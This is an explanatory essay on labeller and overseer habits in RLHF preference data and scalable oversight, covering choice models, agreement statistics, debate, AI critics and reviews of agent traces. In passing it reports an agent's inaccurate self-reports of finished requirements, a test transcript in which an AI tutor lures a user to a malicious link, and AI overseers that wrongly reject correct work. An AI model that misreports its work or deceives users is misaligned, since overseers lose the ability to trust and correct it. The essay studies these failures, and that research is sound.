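Differences between communities are easier to defend than differences within a team. Someone who finds one subreddit too strict can join another, but she can't choose which of its moderators will read her comment. But reaching agreement within a team takes time that volunteers may not have. A moderator of a pregnancy support group told Koshy and colleagues that she and her colleague agree "enough", and that building consensus is not always worth the effort. That seems reasonable for a small forum, where a bad decision affects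 a single comment, but much less so for a marketplace, where a seller can lose her income.

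## Do preference labels describe the response or the labeller?

A judgement used to train a language model can affect its answers to questions the labeller never saw, whereas a bad moderation decision usually affects one post.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People called labellers see two or more responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each response. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score well, while limiting how much it changes from its starting version. Every label rejects one response in favour of another, but there is usually no reference answer to show whether the rejected one was worse.

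### Adding the labeller to the choice model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ[r(A) − r(B)]

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 2 gives 88%. The labeller does not appear in the formula, so it treats any disagreement between two people as chance. Three terms bring her back in:

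P_j(A over B) = σ{c_j × [r(A) − r(B) + w_j × (x(A) − x(B))] + s_j}

x is a feature of the response, such as its length or the warmth of its tone, and w_j is how much more labeller j likes that feature than the average labeller does. A fuller version would have one such term for each feature. s_j is her position habit, which is positive if she leans towards the place where A appears and changes sign if A and B swap places. c_j is her care. It is 1 when she reads normally and close to 0 when she hardly reads at all, which leaves the position habit to decide.

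Suppose Maya and Tom compare two answers, A and B, about storing a cut avocado. They agree that A's advice is slightly better, by 0.5 on the scale of r. B is one unit longer. Maya likes short answers (w = −0.5) and Tom likes long ones (w = 1).

| Labeller | Value inside σ | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who judges only the advice | 0.5 | 62% |
| Maya | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 73% |
| Tom | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 38% |
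| Maya, if she leans towards the second answer (s = −0.5) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 62% |
| Maya with the same lean, hardly reading (c = 0.2) | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 43% |

If Maya and Tom both take normal care and have no position habit, they will make different choices 56% of the time, even though they agree about the quality of the advice. When Maya hardly reads, she chooses A almost as rarely as Tom does, and no one can tell from a single label whether a taste for detail or a lack of attention produced it.

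### Why leniency disappears

Suppose Maya is generous and would give every response two points more than Tom would. Her comparison becomes [r(A) + 2] − [r(B) + 2], which still equals r(A) − r(B), so her generosity doesn't affect her choice.

Doctors and moderators judge each alert or comment on its own against a threshold, but a labeller who must pick one of two responses has no such threshold. Her habits affect the label only if they favour one response over the other, because of its text or its position on the screen. If she can also answer "about the same", she applies a different threshold for how large a difference she needs before choosing.

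*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) notes that preferences tend to vary less between annotators than ratings do, although they still vary a lot. This may be partly because comparisons remove the effect of how lenient each annotator is. Comparisons can also pick up differences that ratings miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators consistently preferred one of two responses in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

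### Length, position and care

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for personal weights in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its participants wrote their own prompts and rated up to four models' responses to each. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses. It compares ratings only within a conversation, which removes the effect of each person's general leniency.

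Length was more strongly linked to ratings than any of the other 11 features measured. A response one standard deviation longer than the others got 5.6 more points out of 100. Longer responses may have been rated higher because they contained more information, so this is not necessarily a bias. Half the responses had 57 words or fewer, and participants did see longer ones as more factual and informative. Any preference for length that everyone shares is already part of r.

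People also differed in how much they rewarded length. The average weight on length was 0.23, and the lasting differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer shorter responses. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, which supports the finding that people differ.

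But six conversations, the typical number, were far too few to tell who had which taste. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the weights separately from each half of a person's conversations, the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.02. This is compatible with real habits, because simulated data with lasting differences as large as the estimated ones gave a correlation of only 0.04 for length. However, the evidence for those habits depends on the statistical model, since a method with fewer assumptions could not rule out that everyone weighted length equally.

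Information about the person hardly helped to predict their choices either. A general model ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised that by 0.13 percentage points, while improving the general model raised it by 1.11. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the same participants two years later. Participants liked a language model tuned to their own old ratings only slightly more than one trained on everybody's.

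A single weight may also describe some people badly. If someone likes added detail until a response reaches 150 words and dislikes it after that, no single weight on length fits them. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that assuming constant weights can distort both the ranking of items and the apparent importance of each criterion.

Human labellers' position habits seem small on average. The annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* preferred the second response more often, by 5.1 percentage points, but stronger models may have written more of the second responses. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order was random, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the AI judges in the same comparison, chose it more than 60% of the time. Individual people may still have position habits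 that cancel out in the average, with some favouring the first response and others the second.

Labellers' care is harder to measure. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses. In 200 trials, the researchers secretly swapped the responses and asked participants to justify the one they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Some who did not report a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had evidently taken in some of what they read. People may also miss a swap because the responses were about equally good or because they have forgotten the wording. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the original choices were careless, but much stronger evidence that asking labellers to explain a choice afterwards is a poor way to check it.

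### How often do labellers agree?

OpenAI reported in 2022 that the labellers who trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Some recent figures are higher and others lower, depending mostly on what people have to judge.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) had three annotators compare pairs using a set protocol and four possible labels, including two kinds of tie. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators instead decided whether a response broke a particular rule, which is not a preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their own choices after three days.

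| Study | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Pairs of labellers | About 73% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Pairs of labellers | 56% |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | All three annotators | 70% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Pairs of annotators | 89% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Each person with herself | 68% |

Two people choosing at random between two options agree 50% of the time, so 56% is very little agreement. The 70% is stronger agreement than it looks, because three people choosing at random among four labels would all agree only about 6% of the time.

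In the last row, people made the same choice in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better", although a sample this small could produce that difference by chance. If every comparison were equally difficult, a 68% repeat rate would mean that a person makes their usual choice 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

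Agreement with oneself helps to interpret disagreement with others. Let p be the chance that one labeller chooses A and q the chance that another does. If their choices are independent, then

average agreement with oneself − agreement with each other = (p − q)²

In the avocado example, Maya would agree with herself 61% of the time and Tom with himself 53%, an average of 57%. They would agree with each other only 44% of the time. The gap of about 12 points comes entirely from their different tastes. If they were equally unsure but had the same tastes, there would be no gap. So 56% agreement about persuasive arguments might mean that people like different arguments, or that each person has only a weak preference. Remembering a first answer can also make someone seem more consistent than they are.

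### Three studies that seem to conflict

Whether a labeller's habits last is a separate matter, and three papers from 2026 appear to give different answers.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators have lasting individual styles. In one of its two datasets, four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. A program identified the annotator from a single label and explanation about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given 50 annotations from the same person, it was right 96% of the time.

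The 96% shows that the differences were consistent, but not that they were large, because averaging makes even a small regularity easy to detect. The program also had the explanations, which reflect writing habits as well as judgement. For example, one annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used more words like "might". The labels also differed, with one annotator choosing "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". But the annotators were not choosing between chatbot responses, and although the evidence shows that their habits were stable across items, it doesn't show whether they lasted over months.

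In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) emphasise that preference labels can be unstable. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same response from the same model differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference to express.

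It is unclear how common this is. In one count, 20% of 683 closely matching pairs had ratings at least 15 points apart, and in another, 55% of about 44,000 pairs did. The larger count probably consists mostly of different responses to the same prompt, since PRISM has roughly 40,000 such pairs. People ought to rate different responses differently. Even in the smaller count, only 65 of the 136 conflicting pairs involved identical responses.

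The labels are also ratings rather than choices. If a labeller is in a generous mood one day, all her ratings go up, which looks like inconsistency but would cancel out in a comparison. She may also have rated the greeting relative to the replies beside it, giving it 100 when they were worse and 10 when they were better.

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, to test whether some people are less consistent than others. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a topic, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. The variance in this ratio was 0.036 between topics but only 0.008 between people. They conclude that inconsistency is not a stable individual trait that anyone could predict.

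However, their measure biases the result toward that conclusion. It divides by each person's own variation, which removes much of the difference between erratic and steady raters before they are compared. A topic that mixes mild and extreme prompts will also make everyone look inconsistent, even people who rate each prompt sensibly. The finding that age, education and politics barely predict inconsistency is more convincing, but inconsistency could still be a stable trait unrelated to any of them.

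Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that a labeller's state while working can shift her choices. For instance, someone worn down by hours of distressing material might come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis and gives some illustrative numbers, but it contains no data from labellers. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation.

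Suppose 20% of labels come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than other labellers to choose the comforting response. If 50% of labels would otherwise favour that response, the share rises to 53%, and collecting more labels under the same conditions will not reduce the shift. In the choice model, strain has this effect only if it changes how much a labeller likes one response relative to the other. A bad mood that lowers her opinion of both equally does not affect her choice.

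### Style, inconsistency and passing state

The three positions are compatible because one concerns a person's average tendency, another how much her choices vary around it, and the third what causes that variation.

Suppose that, on pairs of equal quality, Maya picks the longer response 40% of the time and Tom picks it 60% of the time. An analyst who saw one choice could correctly identify who made it only 60% of the time, but with 50 choices from the same person she would be right about 92% of the time. Maya and Tom would each reverse their own earlier choice on 48% of repeated pairs. Labellers can therefore be easy to identify by their lasting styles even when they are all equally inconsistent.

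How much preference labels vary can depend on the topic, even when each labeller keeps the same habits. If two responses give different doses of a medicine, labellers with different habits may all choose the correct one nearly every time. If both responses are harmless greetings, their choices may depend on length or chance.

A temporary state can produce the same figures. Tom might pick the longer response 50% of the time in the morning and 70% late in a shift. If he does equal amounts of work at both times, his overall rate is still 60%, and he still contradicts himself 48% of the time on pairs repeated at random times. The difference appears only when someone sorts his labels by hour.

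*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses a design that could separate momentary noise from passing states and lasting changes of mind. Participants chose between pairs of kidney patients in up to five sessions, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. Contradictions within a session reflect momentary uncertainty or lapses of attention. If people contradict themselves more often between sessions than within them, something else must have changed, such as their mood or their moral views. A shift that persists would suggest a change of mind rather than a passing state.

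### When the label is an edit

Some preference data comes from people who correct an output instead of choosing between two. *SenseAI* (Kabalisa, 2026) describes 1,439 financial news items about US companies, which OpenAI's models had labelled on a five-point scale from bearish (bad for the share price) to bullish (good for it). A postgraduate finance student then reviewed every label and corrected 51.4% of them. Nearly all the corrections were small, such as changing "slightly bullish" to "bullish", and none reversed the direction.

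Kabalisa, who offers the dataset for sale, concludes that the AI is usually right about direction but hedges too much. The AI called 61% of the items slightly bullish and only 2% bullish, which fits that conclusion, but the reviewer may just use stronger words than the AI does. Someone who changed four out of five "slightly bullish" labels to "bullish" without reading the news would make about 706 light corrections, close to the 715 in the dataset.

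Other patterns in the data fit both explanations. The reviewer corrected labels at about the same rate whether the AI was 60% or 70% confident. The AI's confidence may be uninformative, as Kabalisa argues, or the corrections may have had little to do with its mistakes. After a newer model arrived, moderate corrections almost vanished while light ones continued. The light corrections may have continued because the newer model was as cautious as the old one, or because the reviewer was in the habit of making them.

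With only one reviewer, nobody can compare her corrections with another expert's. Kabalisa sets a target of 90% agreement when she re-reviews old items, but she could meet it through consistent personal taste as easily as through good judgement. She also sees the AI's answer before giving her own, so her label is not an independent reading of the news.

The dataset does include outside evidence: the share price at the time of each label and four hours later. An analyst could check whether shares rose more after the reviewer raised an item to "bullish" than after the reviewer left one at "slightly bullish". None of Kabalisa's six main findings uses this comparison. It could show that the reviewer noticed something the AI had missed, although share prices move for many other reasons. It could not show where "slightly bullish" should end and "bullish" begin, because nobody has said how large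 a price rise each label stands for. The current design therefore cannot separate the AI's errors from the reviewer's taste.

The difference matters if the corrections become training data. Kabalisa proposes treating the AI's label and the editor's correction as a preference pair, with the correction preferred. General leniency cancels out when a labeller compares two responses that someone else wrote, but here the editor supplies one of the two answers. If she habitually moves labels up a step, that step is the only difference between the AI's label and hers, and the reward model will learn to prefer the higher label.

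## What happens when models are harder to check?

Kabalisa's reviewer could read the news item behind each label. An overseer often has nothing as simple to check against when a model writes thousands of lines of code or answers a question outside her field. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check unaided. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the problem as how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI. In one method, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Another breaks a hard task into parts that a person can check, and a third gives the overseer an AI critic that points out possible mistakes. In most of these methods, someone must decide whether the output is wrong, so her correction habits still matter.

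### Fewer errors, harder errors and less attention

As a model improves, it makes fewer errors, and those that remain tend to be harder to see. The overseer's habits can stay the same, so her corrections depend less on the model's errors and more on those habits. In the earlier variance example, the share of variance due to error tracking fell from 25% to 8% with a better system.

Several changes can cause such a drop. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, catching 80% of the wrong ones and needlessly changing 5% of the right ones.

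| | Wrong outputs changed | Right outputs changed | Share of corrections that hit an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 200 errors | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Better model, 20 errors | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Better model, and she can recognise only a quarter of its errors | 5 | 49 | 9% |
| Better model, and she opens only half of the outputs | 8 | About 25 | 25% |

In the second row, she is as good at finding errors as before, but there are fewer to find. She has become worse only in the last two rows, in one because the errors are too subtle for her and in the other because she has stopped looking.

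The share of her corrections that address a real error can't distinguish between these causes. It falls sharply even though her skill is unchanged, and it stays the same when she skips half the work and misses 12 errors instead of four. Her manager might even welcome the lower override rate as a sign that the model has improved.

Final accuracy can be misleading here too. If these are yes-or-no answers, she raises the old model's score from 800 right answers to 920 but lowers the better model's from 980 to 947. If she skipped half the better model's outputs, its score would fall only to about 963. Checking every output is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a needless change.

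### Attention when the AI is usually right

An earlier study, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether a more accurate AI makes people less attentive. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the maths ability of 44 job applicants each. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters received recommendations from an algorithm that was right 85% of the time and others from one that was right 75% of the time, and they were told in their instructions which one they had.

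In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with the less accurate algorithm spent more time on each application than those with the more accurate one, and scored higher on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. They were also right more often, but that difference was not statistically significant. Both groups did better than recruiters who had no AI.

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which checking takes effort. Suppose that checking always reveals the right answer, but a recruiter dislikes the effort as much as a 20-point drop in her chance of being right. If she is 75% sure of the AI's answer, she checks it, because 100 − 20 is more than 75, and she is always right. If a better AI makes her 85% sure, she accepts its answer without checking and is right only 85% of the time. Her choice is sensible given how much she dislikes checking, but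 her employer gets worse decisions with the better AI. Real checking is fallible, so the actual loss would be smaller.

Paying supervisors more could restore their attention, but according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), Bastani and Cachon show that the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

Another group of Dell'Acqua's recruiters received recommendations that were always right, so any change they made was an overcorrection. They still didn't always follow the recommendations, and experienced recruiters did worse with this perfect AI than inexperienced ones. The experienced recruiters did better with the 75% algorithm. Their readiness to think for themselves helped when there were many errors to find, but it hurt their performance with the perfect AI.

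People also miss more errors when errors are rare, though not always through inattention. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When these cells were rarer, students missed a larger share of them but raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they needed stronger evidence before calling a cell cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51% of them. The students knew the percentage in advance, and a doubtful image is more likely to be harmless when most images are. Some of the change was therefore reasonable, unless a missed cancer is so much worse than a false alarm that students should have kept flagging doubtful images anyway.

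### Pooling keeps the habits that people share

A team can reduce the effect of one person's habits by averaging the judgements of several people. If their habits are independent and average out to zero, apart from a bias that they all share, then

expected squared error = shared bias² + variance of individual habits / number of overseers

With a shared bias of 1 unit and individual habits with a variance of 4, the result is:

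| Overseers | From individual habits | From the shared bias | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the judgments of sixteen overseers gives much less error than relying on one, but adding more overseers can't bring the error below 1 because they share a bias. That bias accounts for 20% of one overseer's error and 80% of the error that remains after averaging sixteen.

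Majority votes can make a shared bias worse. If every student has the same 49% chance of catching each rare cancerous cell, a majority vote among seven students will catch only about 48% of them. In the data, Epping and colleagues found that larger groups missed more of the rare cells.

Training a reward model on many people's labels has a similar effect. The model learns one set of scores for everybody, so labellers' opposing tastes for short and long answers largely cancel out. A taste that nearly all labellers share biases the scores, and more labels make that bias easier to learn. A language model trained to earn high scores can then learn to satisfy that taste, even where it has nothing to do with quality. The risk is probably greatest on work that labellers can't check, because they have little to judge by except tone, length and apparent care.

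There is good evidence that image-recognition models pick up shared biases from labels. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app, in which 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Pooling nine people's yes-or-no answers produced labels that missed 28% of these cells. Models trained on the pooled labels missed 24%, so they learned most of the bias.

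Averaging people's answers did not remove this bias, but adjusting the pooled answers to match known ones did. Epping and colleagues asked other users how likely each image was to be cancerous, then adjusted each person's answers using images whose true category was known. The pooled labels still missed about 55% of cancerous cells. In one such pool, about three-quarters of the images rated between 29% and 43% likely to be cancerous were cancerous. When the researchers also adjusted the pooled answers to match the known images, the miss rate fell to about 9%.

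The evidence is less direct for language models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues list earlier findings that the length of an answer sways AI judges and that these judges tend to agree with a view they are told. The models could have learned these preferences from labellers or from ordinary text. To find out which, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on labels with and without a known preference shared by the labellers.

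### What people catch in difficult work

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can correct a model that usually knows more than they do in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The questions covered science, long documents, factual searches and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be behaving suspiciously. Without help, groups of lay participants got 50% right by majority vote, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 69%. The groups were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even choosing perfectly between their answers would have improved on the model's score by only 8.9 percentage points. Today's best models are much stronger, which probably leaves people even less to correct.

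Xu and colleagues then picked questions the model was unsure about. They showed 46 people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| | Model's main answer right | Model's main answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People's accuracy with the suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Took the AI's suggestion | 77% | 61% |

On the questions that the model got wrong, people ended up with a wrong AI answer about 48% of the time, rather than 61%. Those who took the AI's advice on these questions were still right 22% of the time, presumably because the model's second suggestion was sometimes correct.

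People rejected 39% of the model's wrong advice and 23% of its correct advice. Counting each rejection as a correction gives a sensitivity of about 0.5, close to the 0.4 in Berger and colleagues' data on simpler decisions. People who rejected wrong advice found the right answer only 29% of the time.

Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but on the questions the model got wrong, people were five points more accurate with its suggestions than without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The main problem seems to be that these questions were too hard for them either way, though experts might do better.

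The transcripts of suspicious behaviour were more promising. In one set, people tended to catch attempts to coax personal details out of a user, while the model caught suspicious links. Sending each kind of case to whichever was better at it could help, but the model's confidence was useless for sorting them because it was about as high when the model was wrong as when it was right.

### Hidden defects in code

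In programming, researchers can study people who have the right skills and can run tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with an AI agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with an obvious failure, and one with a hidden defect that the built-in checks missed. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds. Repeating the sample test wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

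Participants fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second.

| What participants did | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the built-in one | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

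Participants didn't check more often in the second round, but their checks were more effective. This looks more like greater sensitivity to errors than a lower threshold for changing code, although only a count of needless changes to correct code could confirm this. Between rounds, participants had learned which of their first three solutions had failed. One said afterwards that this suggested "a trap in the questions". Developers seldom get such prompt feedback on the defects they have missed.

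Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but how often people used AI agents made no clear difference. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five.

The study also found limited evidence that attention fades after an obvious failure. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after an obvious failure, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. However, the second figure comes from just six people, and across all the tasks, participants were no better at finding hidden defects after an obvious failure than before one.

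### Reviewing what an agent did

A reviewer may need the record of an AI agent's actions, such as web searches or ticket purchases, because the agent's final answer can look plausible even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

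The second study compared three ways of summarising what an agent had done. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, though, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

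For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one. According to the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The difference in accuracy came from the right answers, of which they rejected two with the old display and none with the new one.

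It saved time, since people who correctly rejected an answer took about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of seven, up from 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green ticks beside the requirements may have reassured them. The ticks were based on the agent's own report of what it had done, which was not always accurate.

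Participants in these studies knew their job was to judge the agent's work, and someone using an agent to save time might check much less. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.

### Do debate and AI critics raise sensitivity?

An AI helper could make an overseer better at spotting errors, or just make her more trusting or more suspicious. Experiments often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate. Greater trust alone could produce this result, since a judge who accepted everything such an adviser argued would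 be right only half the time.

Debate has done better with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AIs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also measured what judges believed beforehand, so that their prior knowledge would not count as a benefit of debate.

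| Study and type of help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Part of the 16-point gain in the newer study may be luck, because the debate group started ten points behind the other group and would probably have caught up a little anyway. The study also found that debate gave weaker AI judges no comparable benefit in most settings and sometimes made them less accurate.

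A gain in sensitivity is a more likely explanation for the COVID-19 result than a better-placed threshold, although either could raise accuracy. If half the claims were false, 70.1% accuracy requires a sensitivity of at least 1.05. A judge who already had that sensitivity would have scored as low as 63% only if her threshold were extreme, for example if she rejected only a third of the false claims.

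It is less certain whether debate will keep working as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues on oversight in four games. Debate was the most successful method for a given gap in strength between overseer and AI, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen AI grew stronger.

AI critics can have weaknesses that adjusting their threshold for flagging errors won't fix. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI judges on clinical notes and found them poor at noticing missing information. The researchers changed what the judges checked, how they answered, how many votes they got and how the prompt was worded, and also had a program rewrite the prompt. Each change affected how readily the judges flagged a problem, but none made them usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

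Human reviewers may not have this blind spot. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of each. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an AI critic would help a physician more by checking what a note contains than by finding what it leaves out.

Breaking a task into parts can also hide what an overseer should look for. Xu and colleagues had a model split questions into smaller ones, answer those it was sure of and pass the rest to people. This helped with questions that required looking up several facts, but it failed on every transcript of possible deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The model split the case into ten questions about things like weeds and keeping cats away,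 and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

### AI overseers have habits too

The five AI overseers that Chen and colleagues tested also had correction habits, so a company that replaces human checkers with AI may not avoid the problem. The overseers checked recommendations, such as a French restaurant within a budget, and could consult real customer reviews. Half of the recommendations failed to meet one of the user's requirements, and in those cases a review on the screen always revealed the problem.

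The overseers still caught nearly every error when a recommendation came with a detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly checked it. But across all five overseers, the account raised the rejection rate for correct recommendations from 39% to 60%, although it contained no new evidence about the restaurants.

The overseers also differed, as people do. Two versions of Claude Opus changed relatively little, while wrongful rejections by Google's Gemma rose from 37% to 58% with the most elaborate account. Alibaba's Qwen had the highest rate of wrongful rejections, and it was almost equally confident when wrongly rejecting a recommendation as when rightly accepting one, so its confidence didn't help identify those errors.

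Simply labelling each review with the restaurant's name fixed part of the problem. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the overseer had complained that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. The labels eliminated that complaint and cut Gemma's wrongful rejection rate from 58% to 30%. Even with labels, three of the five models rejected more correct work as the accounts grew longer. They often treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one that the restaurant had failed.

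Chen and colleagues calculate that the extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a needless rejection. That calculation assumes half of the recommendations are wrong. The same suspicion would be much harder to justify with a better model. If only 5% of recommendations were wrong and overseers behaved the same way, a missed error would have to be about 285 times as bad as a needless rejection.

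Running an AI overseer many times produces less varied decisions than asking many people. One of the Claude models gave different decisions on identical repeats in only about 1% of cases, so a vote among copies of it would nearly always match a single copy's decision. In the pooling calculation, a habit common to every copy is a shared bias, which averaging can't reduce. Combining different models helps only to the extent that their habits differ, and Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor.

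## How can a team find out which one it has?

A team can test its own overseers, human or AI, with methods ranging from reading its logs to running experiments. The simpler checks mainly show how much overseers differ. The team needs reference answers to learn whether overseers correct real errors, and it has to vary what they see to learn whether the AI influences them.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
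|---|---|---|
| Logs: predict corrections from the overseer's name, then from the measured error | Large differences between people | Who is right |
| Overlap: give several people the same outputs | Differences that caseloads can't explain | Biases they all share |
| Repeats: give one person the same output weeks later | How often she contradicts herself | Whether her usual answer is right |
| Seeding: mix known errors with known correct outputs | Sensitivity and threshold | How she handles errors unlike the seeded ones |
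| Randomised display: vary or withhold the AI's output | How far the output moves her final answer | Whether the move is an improvement |
| Judgement first: record her answer before she sees the AI's | Whether she agreed independently or gave way | How she works when she sees the output straight away |

### Logs, overlap and repeats

For the log check, an analyst uses each person's override rate from one period to predict their corrections in the next, then predicts the same corrections from the AI's measured errors. If past override rates predict the corrections much better than the errors do, habit is a likely explanation, but people may also have had different caseloads, or the AI may have made few errors.

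Assigning outputs to reviewers at random keeps one reviewer from getting a much more error-prone set than another. Suppose two reviewers each get 1,000 outputs drawn at random from the same queue, and one overrides 5% while the other overrides 25%. About the same share of each reviewer's outputs must be wrong, so at least one override rate is off from the true error rate by about 10 points or more, though the log doesn't show which.

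Written reasons make a log more useful because someone can check an overseer's claim to have private information. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks for such reasons in *Human review*. The EU data protection supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (EDPS, 2026) recommends recording how often operators agree with each other. It also suggests override frequency as a performance indicator, but that measure alone would give a careful reviewer and a random one the same score if they overrode the AI equally often.

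A team can run an ordinary trial in which several people review some of the same cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a trial in which each participant reviewed 12 randomly assigned court cases, either with or without an AI's recommendations. Some of the 168 cases went to several people in the same group. If a participant ran out of time, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so an analyst who overlooked that rule would mistake slow reviewers for lenient ones.

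A team can measure how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between overseers by showing each person some outputs twice. As with preference labels, it subtracts the rate at which people reverse themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other. If pairs of overseers disagree about 30% of shared outputs and each person reverses herself on 12% of repeats, lasting differences account for 18 of the 30 percentage points. Coaching the strictest and most lenient overseers could not remove the other 12, which come from each person's inconsistency.

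### Changing what overseers see

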